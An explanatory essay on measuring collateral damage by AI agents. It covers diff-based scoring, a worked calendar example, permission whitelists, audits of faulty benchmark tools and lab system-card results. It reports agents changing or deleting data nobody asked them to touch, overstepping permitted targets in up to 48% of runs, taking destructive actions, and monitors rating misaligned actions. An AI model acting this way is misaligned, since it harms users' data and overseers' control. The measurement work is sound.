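Subtracting the structural score from 1 gives the number of missing and extra rows divided by the number of rows changed in either session. Because extra rows increase the divisor, each one lowers the score less than a missing row does. If a task requires changes to two rows, an agent that changes only one of them scores 1/2, while an agent that changes both and also an unrelated row scores 2/3, although each has made one mistake. A single mistake also lowers the score less in larger tasks. An agent that correctly changes all 99 required rows but also deletes one unrelated customer record still scores 0.99.

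Roy and Hölzel tried the method on twenty tasks in Plane, a project-management program. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes changed labels and assignees unrelated to the request, leaving 47 extra rows in one task and 44 in another. If a task required three changes and the agent made all three, 47 extra rows would reduce its score to 0.06. Roy and Hölzel also calculate how much each operation raised or lowered the structural score, which helps them find the step that went wrong.

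Many low scores occurred because some models failed to find the right tool. Plane's tools used the term "work items" for tasks, while the requests used "issues". After Roy and Hölzel revised the tool descriptions, mainly by adding the word "issues", GPT-4.1's average overall score rose from 0.32 to 0.79 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.98. GPT-5's score, which started at 0.95, hardly changed.

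### One task scored by hand

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a review meeting to 11:00. The calendar stores each event as a row with a key, title, start time, room and time of last update. Row 17 is the review, and row 18 is a lunch that should not change.

The agent moves the review correctly, which also updates its last-modified time. Then it deletes the lunch and recreates it with the same title, start and room, and the database gives the new row the key 42. A second agent moves the review correctly but then moves the lunch from 12:00 to 15:00. The table compares both outcomes with a reference state in which the review starts at 11:00 and nothing else has changed. A field counts as different if its value differs from the reference or it exists in only one of the two states.

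| What the scorer uses | Lunch recreated | Lunch moved | Closer to intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 3 | 2 | moved |
| Fields | 9 | 3 | moved |
| Rows, ignoring update times | 2 | 1 | moved |
| Fields, ignoring update times | 6 | 1 | moved |
| Inclusion over those fields | contains the other set | subset | moved |
| The same fields, treating row 42 as row 18 | 0 | 1 | recreated |
| Weights of 10 for a wrong start and 2 for a new key | 2 | 10 | recreated |

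The comparison must first exclude update times. Saving the review always changes one, so if they counted, even a perfect agent would fail an all-or-nothing test. τ-bench has less need for a list of fields to ignore because its tools are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same data.

The keys are harder to deal with. Someone checking the calendar would find the recreated lunch at its original time but might miss the lunch that was moved to 15:00. Yet counting and inclusion both rank the moved lunch as closer to the intent, because a scorer that matches rows by key treats a recreated event as the loss of one event and the addition of an unrelated one. If the scorer treats row 42 as row 18, both rankings reverse.

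Agent-Diff would fail both agents, as would a comparison of whole databases. Agent-Diff tells the models that write its tasks to ignore automatically generated keys, but the first agent would still fail because the deleted row and the new one would be unexplained. Copy-on-Write Scoring would give the first agent 1/3, for one matched row and two extra ones, and the second agent 1/2. It can pair rows that have different keys in the two sessions, but here the reference session has no row for the lunch.

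Treating the two rows as the same event isn't always right either. Suppose another table stores twelve guests' replies, each referring to event 18. Deleting the lunch may delete the replies as well, or leave them attached to an event that no longer exists. The new key should then have a weight above 10, which makes the moved lunch closer to the intent. If nothing refers to the key, its weight can be 0.

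### Comparing actions with permissions

*Task Success Is Not Enough*, which tested how often models act on ambiguous office requests, avoids the problem of matching rows by looking at what the agent did instead of what it left behind. For each task, the designers list the changes the user has authorized. If *W* is the set of changes the agent made and *A* the set of authorized ones, including a few for bookkeeping, the collateral damage is

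*CD* = *W* \ *A*.

This is a whitelist test. A change the agent fails to make adds nothing to *CD*, because the benchmark checks separately whether the agent reached the goal. Recreating the lunch would be a violation whatever key it received. Moving it to 15:00 and back would also be a violation, even though comparing final states could not detect the move.

Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% caused collateral damage, and about half of those affected someone outside the user's workspace. Among runs that reached the goal, 12.8% caused collateral damage, but ambiguous tasks inflate this figure because any change made without asking counts as a violation in them and some of their goals count as reached automatically. In the other tasks, 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal also made an unauthorized change.

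Measuring damage separately from success reveals differences that a goal check would miss. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek caused collateral damage in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Damage was about twice as common when the data contained linked records, such as a recurring series of meetings or a support ticket connected to an email. These rates count a needless comment on an internal ticket the same as an email to the wrong client, although the benchmark labels which violations were visible outside the workspace.

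### When the tools don't do what they report

All these methods assume that the benchmark's own tools work. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked 34 tools from four benchmarks that are supposed to change data. They turned each tool's documentation into precise conditions. For three of the benchmarks, they then ran the tools on fresh data and compared the state before and after each call. For the fourth, they read the code. They confirmed that seven tools were defective.

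MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent submits a change, the tool replies that it has "executed successfully", but no code changes the record. The benchmark's designers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but the agent isn't told. The grader accepts the tool's reply as evidence. Published success rates for twelve models on these tasks range from 0% to 71%, but they measure only whether the models sent the right requests. No records changed, so comparing the stored data would have shown no difference between the best model and the worst.

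Comparing states can also miss a defect. In τ²-bench, the tool that cancels an airline reservation doesn't release the seats. The reference database comes from the same tool, so it contains the same mistake, and its distance from the agent's database is 0.

Another τ²-bench tool adds data to a customer's phone plan. It should refuse if the line is suspended, but the check was disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 sequences in which an agent suspends a line, adds data to it and then reactivates it. The grader passed every sequence with the faulty tool and failed every sequence once they had repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this fault, so the experiment shows that the grader can pass sequences that rely on it, but doesn't show that this happens often.

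AgentDojo, an agent security benchmark, is the only benchmark for which the audit gives a rate for all the tools that change data. At least 5 of the 25 depart from their documentation. For example, the tool for cancelling a calendar event should remove the event but only changes its status, so the event still turns up when the user searches the calendar. A scorer would still find one changed field, exactly as intended.

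### What the laboratories measure

AI companies report on unrequested changes in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether an agent preserves a user's changes and avoids accidentally destroying data. In the harder cases, after working for a long time among files that a simulated user has also changed, the agent has to undo its own changes without touching the user's. The outcome should therefore be compared with the do-nothing state, as in the example of the lamp that the resident switched off.

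OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was significantly better at this than GPT-5.4. But in a separate test that replayed parts of real internal coding sessions, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own. An agent that makes this mistake is working from the wrong reference state and may undo the user's work while trying to undo only its own.

In the replayed sessions, a monitoring model also rates the severity of each misaligned action from 0 to 4. Level 3 made up 0.01% of cases for both models, and level 4 never occurred. The levels rank harms but don't specify how many minor ones equal a serious one, and the monitor assigns them by its own judgement, not from a list of features. On 21 transcripts that people had rated level 3, the monitor assigned at least that level 97.6% of the time, but on 63 borderline transcripts only 69% of the time.

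In a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI noted that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though still at low rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison doesn't count minor unrequested changes, however many there are.

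In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a whitelist test with a yes-or-no result, so the 48% doesn't distinguish small oversteps from large ones. OpenAI warns in the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

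Anthropic's system card of April 2026 covers a broader category, "destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of user-assigned goals", which Anthropic tested partly with a simulated backend. In June, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took such actions. Recklessness depends on what an agent risked, and the final data may not show a risk that caused no harm.
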